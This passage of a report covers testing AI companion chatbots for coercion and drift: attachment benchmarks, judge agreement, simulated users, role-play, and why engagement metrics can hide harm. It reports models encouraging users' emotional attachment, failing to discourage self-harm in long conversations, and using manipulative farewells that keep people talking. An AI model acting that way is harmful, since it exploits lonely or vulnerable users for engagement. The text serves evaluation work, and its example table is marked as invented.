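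EMERGE's eight behaviours do not include guilt-tripping, jealousy or pressure to stay, and it does not yet test long conversations. It also leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data, because it is designed to find harm that has spread beyond that subject. A companion company needs to test for harm both within the subject and beyond it. If its logs contain many goodbyes, for example, it needs to check whether the model has learned to guilt-trip users when they say goodbye.

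### Tests with longer conversations

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who became more attached as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 4 played four invented people in 800 chats of up to 12 turns with eight models. In some chats, the simulated users treated the chatbot as human, professed love for it or let it make decisions for them, and they continued when it objected. In the control chats, they did none of these. When the simulated users did all three at once, six of the eight models encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control chats. The exceptions were the two Claude models.

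Models from the same company scored alike. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training matters more than size, but the evidence is only suggestive because companies differ in many other ways. In a single longer trial of 36 turns, a Grok model called the user "my beloved". But *CoMPASS* measures how a chatbot responds to a clinging user and excludes possessive behaviour that the chatbot starts, so a version of Mira that guilt-trips an unattached user could pass.

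*DelusionEval* shows why conversation length matters. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. The histories come from real people, but mostly from conversations with general assistants. The tested model's replies don't affect what the user says next, so the method can't show a companion making a conversation worse over several turns. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests similar behaviour with 16 simulated cases of 12 turns each, including one theme of romantic attachment.

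*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses more responsive simulated users, trained on real users' messages to AI companions. They disclose more about themselves when the chatbot listens well, and withdraw when it lectures or rushes. The study tested 28 models with 500 user profiles, in Chinese and English. The most common failure was warmth without real support, and three models specialised for role-play ranked near the bottom, so a more immersive Mira might be a worse companion. The benchmark measures the quality of support more than coercion, and because every conversation lasts exactly 20 turns, it shows little about how a model responds when a user wants to leave.

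The way testers reach the model can also change the result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 twenty-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in the ChatGPT app and some through OpenAI's API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed slightly less. Tests of the same API model version two months apart gave opposite results. A companion company should therefore test the complete app, with its filters, instructions and memory, and keep a frozen copy of each version.

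### Do the judges agree with people?

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ measures agreement beyond chance. If a model and a person agree on 80% of replies and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. The judge in *DelusionEval* had a κ of 0.566 against human labels. EMERGE's two judges had κs of 0.59 and 0.60 against one human annotator, but only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception. Their κ with each other was 0.80, so a second model can repeat the first one's mistakes. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's grades with three judges, who gave three different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. Nearly every case therefore had a majority grade, but that grade could still be wrong.

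Human graders also disagree. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours at each turn had a correlation of only 0.41, and both graders agreed more with GPT-5 than with each other. Graders therefore need a definition of a guilt trip with examples, as well as practice rounds, before they grade Mira.

Two judges can rank models in almost the same order and still disagree about whether a model has changed. In *CoMPASS*, two judges' rankings of eight models correlated at 0.98, but the judges reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons between attached and control users. In seven of those, they disagreed about whether attachment had made the chatbot's behaviour better or worse. One judge gave the lowest possible score to 52% of replies and the other to 9%, so the second had less room to record good behaviour. Comparing versions of a model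 depends on detecting differences like these, so ranking models well is not enough to validate a judge for that purpose.

Using the same judge for both versions removes only some errors. Suppose the old Mira's guilt trips are blunt and the judge catches 90% of them, while the new Mira's are subtle and it catches 30%. If the true rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the measured rate will fall from 9% to 6%. Human graders should therefore check a sample from each version, including replies the judge marked harmless. The judge should also come from a different model family than Mira, since the judges in *CompanionBench* gave higher scores to models from their own companies.

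### Simulated and real users

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which used 1,000 real conversations, also warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), however, tests with simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones.

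These studies concern practical tasks, so they don't show how well a simulator imitates a lonely person late at night. An overly cooperative simulator might accept a guilt trip politely and never provoke the harsher second message. *CoMPASS* has the opposite problem, because its simulated users keep pressing after several refusals, when many real people would stop. A company could check its simulator by having consenting adults act out some of the same scripts, with support available, to see whether the difference between model versions remains.

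### Role-play that somebody requested

A character written to be coercive, such as Count Varro, will fail a test for coercion even when the model plays him correctly. Chu, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of real companion chats by removing role-play unconnected to the user's own identity. After they also removed very short chats, 145 of the 553 donated transcripts remained. A company that filtered its tests the same way would leave much of its product untested.

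The judges can instead answer two questions about each reply: whether it is coercive, and whether the description or the user asked for that. The script should also have the user step out of the story, for instance by saying that she has had a bad day and wants to stop playing. These results are invented:

| Character and moment | Coercive replies, old version | Coercive replies, new version | Interpretation |
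|---|---|---|---|
| Varro, during the story | 80% | 82% | He plays the requested part |
| Varro, after the user stops the story | 1% | 12% | Drift |
| Mira, with nobody asking for jealousy | 1% | 6% | Drift |

An average over all the characters would mostly reflect how many vampires the test included. If Varro's first figure had fallen to 20%, that would also have been drift, towards a blander character.

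### Why an engagement test can't replace these tests

An A/B test on users can detect a new version that bores them, but it can't be relied on to detect one that harms them by keeping them talking, because longer conversations improve the score. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested could even show up as an improvement.

If a new version led 1% of users to write five times as many messages and changed nothing for anyone else, the total number of messages would rise by 4%, about the same as the 3.8% gain in engagement depth that Meta measured for version 10. Meta's gain may have had entirely innocent causes, but no one could tell that from the figure alone. Testing more users would only make the company more confident that the harmful version increased engagement, and the reward model's win rate could look normal.

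A fall in engagement isn't a reliable sign of drift, because Mira may also get fewer messages if she stops guilt-tripping people. Measuring retention after a month would catch harm that drives people away, but not harm that makes them dependent.

Random assignment is still useful if the company changes what it measures. Once a version has passed the scripted tests, the company could run a small trial to measure how often users have to repeat a goodbye, how often the model makes advances after a user has refused them, and whether users say weeks later that they are seeing less of their friends. The company would have to decide beforehand what increase would stop the release, and keep to that limit even if engagement went up.
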